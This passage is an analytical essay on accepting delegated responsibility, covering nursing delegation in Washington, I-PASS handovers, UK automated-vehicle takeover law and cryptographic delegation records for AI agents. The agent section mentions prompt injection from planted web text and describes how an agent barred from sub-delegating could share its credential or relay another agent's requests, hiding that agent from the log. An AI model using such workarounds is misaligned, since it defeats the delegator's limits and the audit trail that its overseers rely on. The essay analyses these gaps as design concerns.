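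The statute's immunity for nursing assistants covers work done in the course of their "accurately written, delegated duties". If Denise writes 20 units by mistake and Luis follows her instructions exactly, he arguably loses his protection because the duties were not accurately written. The version for home care aides avoids this problem by protecting those who accurately follow written instructions. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2425* (2026) proposed similar wording for nursing assistants, but it did not require the instructions to be in writing, and it left the old phrase in another section. Without written instructions, Luis would lack his best evidence of what Denise told him to do. LegiList's *HB 2425* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to a rules committee on 3 February.

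Denise is also immune, as long as she acts within her delegation authority. If Walter is harmed even though both followed the rules, he may be unable to claim damages from either, though both still answer to the authorities that license them. Luis's acceptance therefore gives Walter a second person to complain about, but not necessarily one from whom he can recover damages. These immunity provisions cover the nurse and the assistant but do not mention their employer.

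Everyday practice gives more reason to worry about blame than the text of the rules does. An assistant may agree because refusing would annoy a manager, and the record will then show only that he "verified responsibility". The form has no space for Luis to write that he asked for another practice session first. Adding that space would make the record fairer to him and more useful to Denise.

### Restating as a form of acceptance

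Luis's yes shows that he is willing, but not that he has understood. Denise can test a physical skill by watching him perform it. When a delegate mainly needs information, hospitals instead have the delegate restate what they have just been told.

At handover, a doctor finishing a shift passes patients to a colleague. The national nursing guidelines do not cover handovers between licensed staff at the same level, because responsibility for the patient moves to the receiver. The best-known handover method is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor summarises the main points, asks questions and repeats what she has to do. If she says she will check a child's blood test at midnight and the result is due at ten, the outgoing doctor can correct her before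 leaving.

In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2014, Starmer, Spector and colleagues compared error rates before and after the programme was introduced among trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm caused by an error, fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Non-preventable harm hardly changed, which suggests that the later patients were not simply less vulnerable. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods.

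These are large improvements, but they do not show how much the receiver's restatement contributed. The hospitals introduced it together with the rest of the mnemonic, a standard written handover document, communication training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign. Any of these could have reduced errors, and no group of doctors used the whole programme without the restatement. The study also had no comparison hospitals that carried on as before, and errors fell by a statistically significant amount at only six of the nine hospitals. To isolate the effect of the restatement, researchers would need to train two groups identically and have only one of them restate.

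Later studies have not settled the matter. Starmer and colleagues extended the programme to 32 hospitals in *Implementation of the I-PASS Handoff Program in Diverse Clinical Environments* (2023). The share of spoken handovers in which the receiver gave a summary rose from 31 to 83 per cent, and reported adverse events related to handovers fell by 47 per cent. But the other parts of the handover improved at the same time, and the adverse event count came from staff surveys, which are weaker evidence than the 2014 study's review of patient records.

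Results were less encouraging in Argentina, where Jorro-Barón and colleagues (2021) introduced I-PASS in six children's intensive care units one after another, using the units still waiting as a comparison. Handovers became more complete, but the rate of preventable adverse events did not change. Six units are too few to rule out a benefit, and intensive care differs from an ordinary ward. Still, this trial had a comparison group, which the 2014 study lacked.

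Part of the case for restating is that a receiver can't summarise a patient's condition without having taken some of it in, whereas she can sign a form without reading it. A wrong summary also exposes the misunderstanding while both people are still in the room. But restating doesn't show that the receiver is willing, because an incoming doctor usually has to take the patients on her shift whether she wants to or not.

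### Competence and the freedom to say no

Luis's acceptance tells Denise something only if he can judge the task. He has to know what a safe injection involves, whether his skill has faded and which changes in Walter's condition he can't handle. The required courses and the demonstration give him a basis for that judgement, and they let Denise check it instead of taking his word. In home and community care, Washington also lets nurses delegate nursing tasks only to registered or certified assistants and certified home care aides, except for simple tasks such as taking blood pressure.

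Software does not qualify under that restriction, even if an AI agent could judge its own competence. WSNA's *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (2026) describes a separate law, in force since June 2026, that bars AI systems from presenting themselves as nurses or suggesting that they provide nursing services.

Luis must also be able to refuse without being punished. The Washington State Board of Nursing tells assistants that they may refuse and that the law protects them when the reason is patient safety. The protection serves Walter as much as Luis. If Luis lost shifts for refusing, he would say yes whether or not he could inject safely, and Denise could not rely on his answer.

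## Automated driving: who must take responsibility before the car may drive itself

Self-driving cars raise the problem of acceptance twice, once when the driver hands control to the car and again when the car hands it back. British law requires a company to take responsibility before the first handover, and relies partly on a deadline for the second. Denise can spend an afternoon finding out whether Luis is able and willing to give an injection, but a driver asked to take over on a motorway has a few seconds and may be watching a film when the request comes.

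Suppose Priya's car can drive itself on motorways. She switches the system on and starts a film. Twenty minutes later the car reaches roadworks it can't handle.

### The company behind the car

The UK Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* in May 2024 to regulate self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. It lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road in order to step in immediately. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle passes. Priya's car might pass only on motorways in daylight.

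Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* describes this as a company responsible for the vehicle's behaviour while it is driving itself. The Act requires the government to write rules ensuring, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the entity is of good repute and good financial standing, and can competently make sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. If a software update two years after the sale made Priya's car brake too late, the company would have to deal with the problem.

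The Act leaves the application procedure to later regulations, but under it the authorisation takes effect when the Secretary of State enters it in a public register, which must name the entity. Until then Priya is legally the driver, however well her car drives. New York similarly withholds Tom's authority until he has signed, but it does not check his finances. The financial check matters because a company's promise to answer for a car is little use if the company can't pay.

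The sections that create the role say that a person is "designated" and don't expressly require the company to agree. But they also refer to a person "seeking to become" an entity, and a company that must meet these conditions, and perhaps pay fees, is unlikely to hold the role without having asked for it. In practice, a company accepts the role by applying for it.

The Act does require an individual's explicit consent in one case. If the rules make a company nominate someone to be responsible for the information it gives the government, they must forbid nominating anyone who has not consented. This requirement is sensible because a company chooses whether to enter the market, but a manager could nominate an employee without asking her.

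One authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so a single application might cover a hundred thousand cars and every lane change they make. Luis, by contrast, agreed to one task for one patient. The company accepts a whole class of actions in advance, within the places and conditions the authorisation lists, rather than approving each journey.

The company cannot leave its role as easily as Luis can leave his. The Secretary of State may withdraw an authorisation with the company's agreement, or without it if, for example, the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction. The same part of the Act gives the company no right to resign by letter. Walter would still have Denise if Luis left, but if Priya's carmaker could resign, its cars would still be on the road with nobody responsible for them.

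### What the driver no longer answers for

Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, Priya is the "user-in-charge" while the system is driving and she is in the car, in a position to take control. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, so the police cannot prosecute her if it speeds or fails to signal. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), pair this immunity with civil sanctions on the company.

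The immunity also covers some consequences that occur after Priya takes over. If the car gets into a bad position and she takes the wheel a second before it crosses a solid line, she is protected unless her driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver in those circumstances.

She still has to be fit to drive. The immunity doesn't extend to the driver's condition or qualifications, and for other purposes the law treats her as the driver, so she can't get drunk and let the car take her home. She also loses the immunity in four situations:

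- The car has asked her to take over and the time allowed has run out.
- The car stops somewhere illegal and she chooses to get out and leave it there.
- The car uses a toll road and nobody pays.
- Priya has tampered with the equipment so that the system works outside its authorised places or conditions, or she knows that someone else has.

Government decisions that Priya could not reasonably know about don't count against her. For example, if the Secretary of State suspends the authorisation on Tuesday morning and she relies on the car that afternoon, she keeps her immunity.

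All of this concerns criminal offences and penalty charges. Compensation for an injured person depends on separate rules about insurance and civil liability.

### The state of the law in late 2026

Priya cannot use these rules yet. The Act forbids the Secretary of State to authorise a vehicle until a statement of safety principles is in force, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first one. Simon Lightwood MP told Parliament on 17 June that the government would submit the statement in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Under the draft, automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the government's press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

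Most of the detailed rules are still missing too. The trade magazine Business Car reported a plan to consult on them in the second half of 2026 and have them in place from the second half of 2027. By the autumn, the trade body techUK expected the consultation around the turn of the year (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*).

Rules on advertising will take effect first. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) that, from 7 January 2027, companies may use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to promote only authorised vehicles. The penalties include up to two years in prison. The Department for Transport justified the rules in *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) on the grounds that misleading marketing can make drivers think they need not watch the road. A driver who believes an advertisement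 may therefore behave as if a company had accepted responsibility when none has.

### The handover back to the driver

The Act requires cars to give the driver enough time to take over but doesn't say how many seconds that is. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does specify this for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without further input from the driver at up to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Newer systems may soon fall outside this regulation, because a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt those approved under a broader UN regulation on automated driving.

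Priya has to switch the system on by a deliberate action. It must not start unless she is in her seat, belted and available to take over again. The road and weather must also be suitable, the car must have detected no relevant fault in itself, and a data recorder must be working.

When the car meets something it can't handle, it issues a "transition demand", a request to take over. The sequence is as follows:

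1. At 0 seconds the car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It stops the film on its built-in screen. It continues to drive and may slow down, but it doesn't normally stop.
2. By 4 seconds at the latest, the warning becomes more intense and includes a vibration or similar physical signal if the car is moving.
3. At 10 seconds at the earliest, if Priya has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" that brings it to a halt with its hazard lights on.
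4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The car stays where it is until someone drives it, and the system won't start again until the next time someone starts the engine.

The car may begin stopping immediately if it has a severe fault. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before it gets there. For roadworks that are not on the map, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects them.

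The stop should be firm but not violent, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. The car should choose the safest stopping place available, such as the hard shoulder if it can change lanes safely. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. Priya can take over at any time while the car slows.

Under the regulation, Priya can take over in three ways. She can use the off switch, which must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and designed to ensure that she is steering when she uses it. She can hold the wheel and override the system by steering, braking or accelerating. Or she can take hold of the wheel in response to the demand, provided the car confirms that she is attentive. The car can check this by detecting that she is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, or that her head movements are directed towards driving.

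Priya does not take charge by resting a knee against the wheel or by pressing the brake with her hands in her lap. If a collision is imminent, the car may delay the handover until the danger has passed. Once the handover is complete, the car must not switch to a lesser mode that continues to steer or hold its speed, because Priya might then think it was still doing part of the driving.

All of this is acceptance by conduct, as when Tom accepted his appointment by paying the roofer. A court would have to decide afterwards what Tom's payment meant, whereas the regulation specifies in advance which movements count as acceptance, and the car checks for them before it gives up control.

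### One handover in seconds

Under the UN regulation, control returns to Priya only when she takes it or the car has stopped. Under the British Act, criminal responsibility can return to her before then, when the transition period ends, even if she has done nothing, so she can be responsible for a car that she is not driving.

The table below follows one handover at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second. It assumes that British rules will set a ten-second transition period, that the car starts to brake as soon as that period ends, and that Priya's carmaker is the registered entity.

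| Time | What happens | Who controls the car | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | Priya watches a film | The system | The carmaker; Priya is immune |
| 0 s | The car detects roadworks, stops the film and asks Priya to take over | The system | The carmaker; Priya is immune |
| 4 s | The warning becomes stronger and the seat vibrates | The system | The carmaker; Priya is immune |
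| 10 s | The transition period ends, the car alerts Priya to this and begins to brake | The system | Priya can be prosecuted as the driver; the carmaker still answers for whether the car stops safely |
| 17.5 s | The car is stationary, with its hazard lights on and the system off | Nobody, until Priya drives off | Priya can be prosecuted as the driver; the carmaker answers if the car stopped unsafely |

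The car travels 300 metres during the ten seconds and about 113 metres more while braking. If Priya takes the wheel at 6 seconds, control and responsibility return to her at the same time. If she takes it at 13 seconds, she has been exposed to prosecution for three seconds while she was not driving.

The offence Priya might be prosecuted for depends on what goes wrong. Suppose that at 14 seconds the car moves towards the hard shoulder and hits a van it should have detected. The Act requires rules that make the car deal safely with a driver who doesn't respond. If the car has broken those rules, Priya regains her immunity. She needs only enough evidence to raise the breach as an issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

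Now suppose the car stops in its own lane, exactly as designed, and the police consider charging Priya over the obstruction. She has no immunity this time, but the Act still doesn't treat everything the car does as her doing. A court would judge her as it would any driver who sat still through seventeen seconds of warnings. She might well be convicted for that, although losing the immunity is not in itself an offence.

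The exact time of each event could decide a case. To rely on the immunity in the ordinary way, Priya has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. It is hard to prove from memory whether 9 or 11 seconds had passed. The data recorder in the UN regulation is meant to establish the interactions between the system and the driver, so it would serve as a consent record for the handover.

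The rules on access to that record could be fairer to drivers. The Act allows the government to make the company share data. It mentions public authorities and private businesses such as insurers as recipients, but not the user, who may need the data most. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary for insurers, says that establishing whether the system or a human was in control is fundamental to claims. It is just as important to someone who has to prove in a criminal court which of them was in control.

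The British rules will also have to match the car's behaviour. Under the UN regulation, a demand continues until the driver switches the system off or the car begins its stopping manoeuvre, but the Act's transition period is a fixed time that starts with the demand. If Britain set that period at eight seconds and the car began its stopping manoeuvre after ten, Priya would be open to prosecution during the last two seconds, while the car was still driving normally and signalling her to take over.

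### Waiting for an answer at 30 metres a second

In the two-sided version of Ana's delegation, nothing happens until A's company accepts. This delay is acceptable because leaving a hotel room unbooked for a day or two harms nobody. A moving car always needs a driver, so the UN regulation keeps the system driving while the handover to the human is pending. If the human doesn't take over, the system continues for at least ten seconds, unless it has a severe fault, and then ends the task in the least dangerous way available.

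Any arrangement that waits for acceptance needs a similar fallback. For Walter's injections, this was Denise's duty to provide cover. The fallback need not be perfect. A stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, so the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes while coming to a stop. A severe fault may also leave the car unable to meet the normal requirements when it most needs to stop. But it would be much worse if the system stopped driving after ten seconds when nobody had taken over.

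The deadline in the Act is harder to reconcile with acceptance. In contract law, a person who makes an offer can't normally declare that silence will count as acceptance. Under the Act, if Priya stays silent throughout the transition period, she can again be prosecuted as the driver.

One defence of the deadline is that Priya agreed to it when she switched the system on, because she knew, or should have known, that it might ask for her help and that she would have to respond. The argument is reasonable if the carmaker explained the terms. It fits the UN regulation, which requires a deliberate action by the driver, better than it fits the Act, which gives the role to anyone in a position to take control while the system is driving. That person has the duty because of where they sit, much as some AI laws impose duties on whoever plays a certain role.

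A better, practical defence of the deadline is that without it, Priya could ignore every demand and remain immune, while her car stopped on motorways and everyone behind her bore the consequences. The deadline gives her a reason to respond. It is tolerable because the car has warned her, it has continued to drive in the meantime, and the company remains responsible if the fallback fails. If any of those conditions were missing, the deadline would just let the company get rid of a problem it had been paid to handle.

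The same conditions would apply if A couldn't finish Ana's booking. A could fairly tell her that the trip would be her responsibility again in ten minutes only if she was likely to see the message and could still cancel the room A had reserved. If A had already paid for half the trip, she would be left to sort out a partly paid booking.

### Drivers who are not ready

A common objection to this kind of handover is that Priya cannot get ready to drive safely in ten seconds. A car passes the self-driving test on the assumption that nobody is watching the road in order to step in immediately. With little warning, she has to stop thinking about the film, find out which lanes are closed and notice the lorry beside her. A more reliable system makes this harder in one respect, because she will take over less often and so get less practice.

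The UN regulation requires the car to check only that Priya is available, not that she is ready. The car must treat her as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, have each shown within the last 30 seconds that she is available. If it can't confirm this, it has to warn her immediately and issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. This should catch a driver who has fallen asleep, but it won't, and isn't meant to, catch one who is awake and absorbed in a film.

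The check at the moment of takeover is stricter, but it has a similar weakness. A driver can look straight ahead and still not understand what she sees, and she has no time to restate the situation the way an incoming doctor does under I-PASS. Measuring how quickly drivers grab the wheel doesn't help much either. A person can do that in two seconds and need much longer to work out whether the next lane is free, so experiments that stop timing at the first touch will overstate how ready drivers are.

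Neither text settles how long a user needs to take control. The Act requires that the demand give the user enough time to prepare to take control and then take it, and that people with disabilities can perceive it. The UN regulation makes the car wait at least ten seconds before stopping itself, but that minimum is not a finding that drivers are ready by then. The law firm Slaughter and May reports in *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* that the Department for Transport has raised the possibility of a minimum interval for Britain.

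Supporters of the design can reply that Priya's readiness matters less than it seems, because the car stops if she doesn't respond, for example if she has a heart attack at 2 seconds. The deadline has no exception for illness, but a court would treat her like any other driver who fell ill at the wheel. The system may also weaken or ignore steering or pedal inputs that would cause an imminent collision, which partly protects against a panicked reaction.

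The reply works less well for a driver who takes over badly than for one who does nothing. Once Priya grabs the wheel at 6 seconds, the system is off and the car will no longer stop itself. She is then responsible for any mistake she makes, even if she makes it because she looked up only a moment earlier. She may also be blamed because she was the nearest human. Letting the car stop would sometimes be safer, but the approaching deadline pushes her to take the wheel before she understands the traffic. Luis would face similar pressure if he lost shifts for refusing.

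Britain could reduce this pressure by lengthening the transition period, or by specifying that a driver who lets the car complete a safe stop has not driven carelessly. The second change would leave the company no worse off as long as its fallback worked. It would also weaken the driver's incentive to respond, so the government would have to decide whether it is more worried about drivers who ignore a demand or about drivers who obey it too soon.

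The Act also provides for "no-user-in-charge" journeys, in which nobody in the car ever has to take over the driving. The government may license an operator for these journeys, with general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. The operator must meet the same kinds of conditions on repute, finances and capability as the self-driving entity. Passengers don't have to watch the road, because a company has agreed in advance to deal with problems such as roadworks.

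## Delegation records in software: one signature or two

Before a self-driving car gives up control, it checks that Priya has taken over and is paying attention. When one program delegates to another over the internet, designers rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a short code from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key produced the code and that nobody has altered the document since. A system can easily require both sides to sign, and at least one identity protocol does. But three 2026 designs for AI agents let a grant take effect without the delegate's signature.

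### Cooperative delegation in KERI

KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure) is a protocol for online identifiers that their holders control with keys, without a central registry. Each identifier has an append-only log where its holder records its keys and every change to them. Trust Over IP's *KERI specification* calls its form of delegation "cooperative" because the delegator and the delegate must both write something before a delegated identifier is valid.

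Suppose A's company wants hotels to be able to see that B acts under its authority. With KERI, this takes three steps:

1. B's operator creates B's keys and writes the first entry in B's log. The entry lists B's public keys and names A as the delegator. The operator signs it with B's private key.
2. A's company computes a digest of that entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the entry. It adds a signed entry containing the digest to A's log.
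3. A hotel receives a message signed by B, reads B's log and sees A named as the delegator. It then looks for the matching digest in A's log. Unless it finds the digest there, or someone supplies it, the hotel must not treat B's identifier as valid.

In KERI, the delegator acts last: B applies and A approves. In the two-sided version of Ana's trip, Ana first stated the task and A's company then agreed to it. The order would hardly matter for a contract, since either party can make the offer. But B's entry contains keys and technical settings, with no task, price or date, so B's operator has very little to agree to.

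An older version of the rules, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *KID0007*, tied B's signature to a particular approval by requiring B's entry to give the exact place of that approval in A's log. The current version only requires B to name A. That choice is permanent because B's identifier is a digest of B's first entry, so B's operator would need a new identifier to work under a different delegator.

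Once A has approved, B can sign messages, but it can't replace its own keys without another approval in A's log. This rule is mainly meant to stop a thief who steals B's keys from taking over the identifier. A thief with only A's signing keys can't replace B's keys either. The reasons given for requiring cooperation all concern theft and recovery, not liability.

B's signature proves that whoever wrote the entry held B's private key and chose to name A. WebOfTrust's glossary entry *nested cooperative delegated identifiers* describes the result as two commitments, each signed by the party making it. A therefore can't make B its delegate without B's participation, which prevents the kind of unwanted delegation that worried Barka and Sandhu.

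The signature doesn't prove that anyone at B's company understood what A wanted, or that the company will refund a room booked for the wrong week. It doesn't even prove that a second company exists. Organisations commonly use KERI delegation to spread a heavy load of signing over many sets of keys, and in that case one organisation may well control both logs and produce both signatures.

A KERI entry can also include digests of other documents, so B's operator could add the digest of a page of terms, and its signature would then cover those terms. A court would still have to decide what the terms meant and whether the person who held B's key could bind the company.

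KERI's procedure for custodians comes closer to requiring acceptance. An owner can let a custodian do the everyday signing for an identifier while she keeps the keys that control any change of custodian. To appoint a new custodian, she writes an entry containing that custodian's public keys, and she and the new custodian must both sign it. In the specification's example, each side has three keys and must sign with at least two. The outgoing custodian doesn't have to sign, so the owner can dismiss a custodian on her own. But she can't appoint one who refuses to sign, much as Denise can't hand over supervision to a nurse who won't sign the form.

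### Three drafts without the delegate's signature

The three designs for AI agents are proposals in the form of Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lapses after six months unless someone updates or replaces it, and it carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. Only the third draft is intended to become a standard.

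**The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP).** When B pays a hotel, B may be unable to check that a human authorised the trip. The instruction could have come from Ana through A, or from text that an attacker planted on a web page. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) calls this an accountability gap and cites a survey of 30 deployed agents in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

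HDP attaches a signed token to the task. The token identifies Ana, describes in ordinary language what she approved, and can list the tools and resources the agents may use. Each agent that handles the task adds an entry with its identifier, the time and a summary of its planned actions.

In the August draft of *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), one party, the issuer, signs Ana's authorisation and every later entry with the same key. The draft defines the issuer as a system or person acting on behalf of the human. If A's company is the issuer, neither Ana nor B signs anything, and the entry about B is only a statement by A's company. A future version should let each agent sign its own entry.

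An HDP token is valid from issue until it expires, by default after 24 hours, but it doesn't itself confer authority. Some other system has to give B access to the money and stop it from overspending. HDP has no standard field for a sum of money, so Ana's $2,000 limit would probably go in the free text, where software can't reliably enforce it.

The record can also be incomplete. Each signature covers only the entries before it, so someone can delete the last entry and the shortened token will still pass every check. The August draft makes this correction to the March paper, which treats the removal of any entry as detectable. If B's entry came last, A's company could remove it without leaving a trace in the token. An agent can also act without adding an entry. As one remedy, Dalugoda suggests that each recipient acknowledge how many entries it saw. That would at least require a response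 from B's side, but B would be confirming only the number of entries, not the task.

HDP lets two people authorise a task together, using linked tokens signed by each person's issuer. Both people grant authority, as in Ibrahim and Li's group delegation.

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) focuses mainly on the company between the user and the agent. A's company first shows Ana the instructions it will give A, along with the proposed permissions, prohibitions and time window. Ana then uses her own key to sign a receipt containing these limits and a digest of the instructions.

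The signed receipt goes to an append-only log, which returns a timestamp and proof of entry. A may not act until that proof arrives. The delay between Ana's signature and the start of A's authority is only for logging, and nobody asks A's company whether it agrees. Before each action, A runs up to fifteen checks, one of which compares the company's current instructions with the digest that Ana signed. A also signs a log entry for every action, naming the receipt that authorised it.

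The log proves what Ana signed and when, but it doesn't prove what A's company showed her, because the company never signs the receipt. The company could say that it showed her different instructions and that the digest in her receipt is wrong. A's later log entries weaken that excuse, since A should have refused to act if the digests didn't match, but those entries come from software that the company itself runs. Nelson therefore goes too far in claiming that the log can prove any departure by the company from its instructions without anyone having to trust another party.

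A signature from A's company on the same receipt would remove the excuse altogether. It would add little delay, because the company has to present the instructions anyway. But the company would be confirming only its instructions to A, unless they also contained a promise to Ana about the result.

Before Ana signs, the protocol lets A carry out a simulated version of the task, much as Luis demonstrated the injection. The simulation has no access to real accounts, and the system records everything A tries to use. Ana can then base her permissions on what A did. The simulation would show that A tries to use her calendar, but not that it can pick the right week.

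The OAuth framework lets one application use a person's account with another service without learning the password. An authorization server issues the application a token, which the application presents to the service. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to agents that delegate to other agents.

When A wants B to book the hotel, A asks the server for a token for B. The server checks that A's token is valid, permits delegation and covers everything B would receive. It also checks that B's identifier is genuine and active. It then writes a record of who delegated to whom and when. A can add B's permissions and a summary of the task to this record. The server must sign the record and A should sign it too, but it has no field for B's signature. B's authority starts when the server issues the token.

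Liu and colleagues want A's signature so that a compromised server can't invent a delegation that A never made, and so that A can't later deny one that it did make. Much the same reasoning would justify a signature by B. Without it, A and the server can produce a valid record that names B as the delegate even if B's company has never heard of the booking.

The draft says the server should ask the user for approval if the agent is new to her, if the operation is risky, such as a payment, or if the delegation crosses into another organisation's systems. B's hotel booking meets all three conditions. Ana might therefore be asked to approve B, but no one would ask B's company to approve the job.

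One design, Agent Accord, does include the missing step, as a "signed bilateral acceptance event" that records what both sides agreed. It is a draft about the terms on which web crawlers may use websites, and so far it consists of templates and schemas, with no claim to a working exchange of receipts. Accepting a website's terms also differs from accepting a delegated task, because the crawler agrees only to rules of access.

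### Hardman and Karp on two-way delegation

On 3 April 2026, HDP came up on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list about digital credentials. Hardman (2026) suggested that designers distinguish one-way from two-way delegation. In one-way delegation, the delegator gives away authority with almost no conditions. In two-way delegation, the delegate must report back, or the delegator must countersign some or all of the delegate's actions. He gave KERI as an example, because the delegator can require a countersignature before a delegate delegates further and can cancel the delegation unilaterally.

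In this proposal, the delegator provides the extra signature. For Ana's trip, A's company would countersign B's booking before it took effect, and could have caught the wrong week if its software had compared the dates. This is a form of supervision, more like Denise's regular visits than Luis's agreement to give the injections.

Karp (2026) replied a few hours later that any delegator can add two-way delegation without a standard. A's company could give B access to a small program instead of the payment card itself. The program would pass on only the requests that A's company approves. Engineers call this a "caretaker", and Karp traces the idea to the 1970s, when it was meant to make permissions revocable.

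He also objected to blocking further delegation. If B may not delegate to another agent, C, it can still give C its own credential. C then gets all of B's permissions instead of a few, and the log no longer shows which of the two acted. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues that Karp edits, describes a second way around the ban. B can pass on C's requests as if they were its own, which also hides C's role from the log.

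Hardman wanted the delegator to keep more control, while Karp wanted to preserve a chain in which each delegator knows whom to hold responsible for misuse. In an earlier message, which Hardman's post quotes, Karp wrote that this works even if the identifiers are opaque to everyone else, because each delegator knows its own delegate. The August draft of HDP contains a similar passage. Neither man was arguing about whether a delegate should accept liability. A's company can learn from a chain exactly which delegate misused a permission even if that delegate's company never promised to pay for anything.

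Karp's first point does apply to acceptance. A's company could write a caretaker that releases money for the hotel only after B's company has signed the terms. This would work without a standard, as long as B's company is willing to sign. A common format would become useful once A dealt with hundreds of agents, because their operators might all have different forms.

He also warns that if B's company took an hour to sign, A's developers would be tempted to let B use A's credential in the meantime. The log would then show A booking the room itself, and Ana would have a worse record than if nobody had asked B's company to sign.

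Another participant, posting as Morrow, raised a difficulty specific to AI. Between receiving a delegation and using it, an agent may lose part of its context, restart or move to a new model, whereas a person remains the same person. If B signed for the booking on Monday and its operator replaced the model on Tuesday, it's unclear what the signature shows about how B will behave on Wednesday.

Nelson partly solves this problem by letting the receipt include a measurement of the model. If the measurement changes, A has to stop until Ana authorises it again. This is safe but could become tiresome with a model that changes every few weeks. A signature by the company avoids the problem, because the company remains bound by its agreement whichever model it runs.

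### Four disputes about Ana's trip

The value of each signature depends on who later denies what. Suppose A's company has told B to spend no more than $700 on the room. The table lists four possible disputes and the evidence that would settle each.

| Dispute | Record that settles it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ana denies that she authorised the trip | The grant, with Ana's own signature | Whether she understood it |
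| B's operator denies having seen the $700 limit | The terms, with the operator's signature | Whether anyone there read them |
| B pays $900 for the room | The terms and a record of the payment | Who bears the extra $200 |
| A chose an agent known for confusing dates | No signature alone; Ana also needs evidence of how A chose B | Whether A's company had promised to choose carefully |

The first dispute is about authorisation, so a signature from B would be useless. Nelson's receipt is the strongest evidence because it is signed with Ana's own key. The value of an HDP token as evidence depends largely on who issued it. If A's company did, the signature only records the company's own claim, which Ana disputes. The OAuth record carries the server's signature and can refer to the original consent, which helps if the server is independent of A's company and has kept a good record of what Ana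 approved.

The delegate's signature matters in the second dispute. A one-sided record may show that the limit existed, and perhaps that A sent it, but B's operator can still reply that its system received only the words "book a room near the conference". If B kept action logs of the kind Nelson describes, an entry signed by B that named a receipt containing the limit would make this reply hard to believe. B's signature on the terms would be better, because the operator could no longer say that they had never arrived. B's signature in KERI wouldn't help, because the entry it covers contains no spending limit.

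In the third dispute, B spent $900 against a limit of $700, so the overspending is clear whether or not B accepted the limit. A payment system that enforced the limit would have prevented the dispute. Ana may have no complaint about the limit, because the whole trip can still cost less than $2,000. The injured party is A's company, which set the $700 limit. If B's operator had agreed to stay under $700 and cover any excess, A's company could claim the $200 under that agreement. Otherwise it would have to rely on the general law.

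The fourth dispute is the hardest to settle with records of this kind. The chain shows that A delegated to B, so Ana at least knows where to complain. Because responsibility follows the links of the chain, as Bucci and colleagues describe, she can go to A's company without learning who runs B.

To show that A chose badly, Ana would also need to know what A's company knew about B, such as how many of B's earlier bookings had gone wrong. HDP and the OAuth draft can both include a summary of the task, but neither requires a record of why the delegate was chosen. Denise, by contrast, has to check Luis's training and competence before she delegates to him. A signature from B might even hurt Ana's case, because A's company could present it as an assurance that B could do the job.

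### Whether using a token amounts to acceptance

A sceptic could say that the second signature is unnecessary because B accepts the task by using the token. B could have chosen not to use it, and the law already treats some conduct as acceptance, as it did when Tom paid the roofer. When B belongs to another organisation, Liu and colleagues have A give B a signed grant, which B must present to its own organisation's server to get a usable token. B therefore has to act before its authority starts, which looks a lot like accepting an offer.

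What the use of a token proves depends partly on the kind of token. A bearer token works for anyone who has it, so its use proves only that somebody had a copy. A token that works only with B's private key is better evidence that B used it, unless B shares that key with other agents, as agents in many organisations do.

Even if the token is tied to B's key, the operator may not have known the terms. In OAuth, the limits inside a token are mainly for the service that checks them, and software can normally present a token without reading it. B could send the token to a hotel's booking system without B's software ever processing the $700 limit. A program can also sign terms without understanding them, but a signature on the terms fixes which ones the operator is answerable for. Without that signature, the operator can plausibly say that it never looked inside the token.

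The larger problem is that using a power differs from promising a result. Tom's payment made him answerable because the uniform act attaches known duties to using the power. The three drafts attach no such duties to using a token. If B presents one and books the wrong week, the log proves that B made the booking, but the token doesn't specify whether B's company must refund it.

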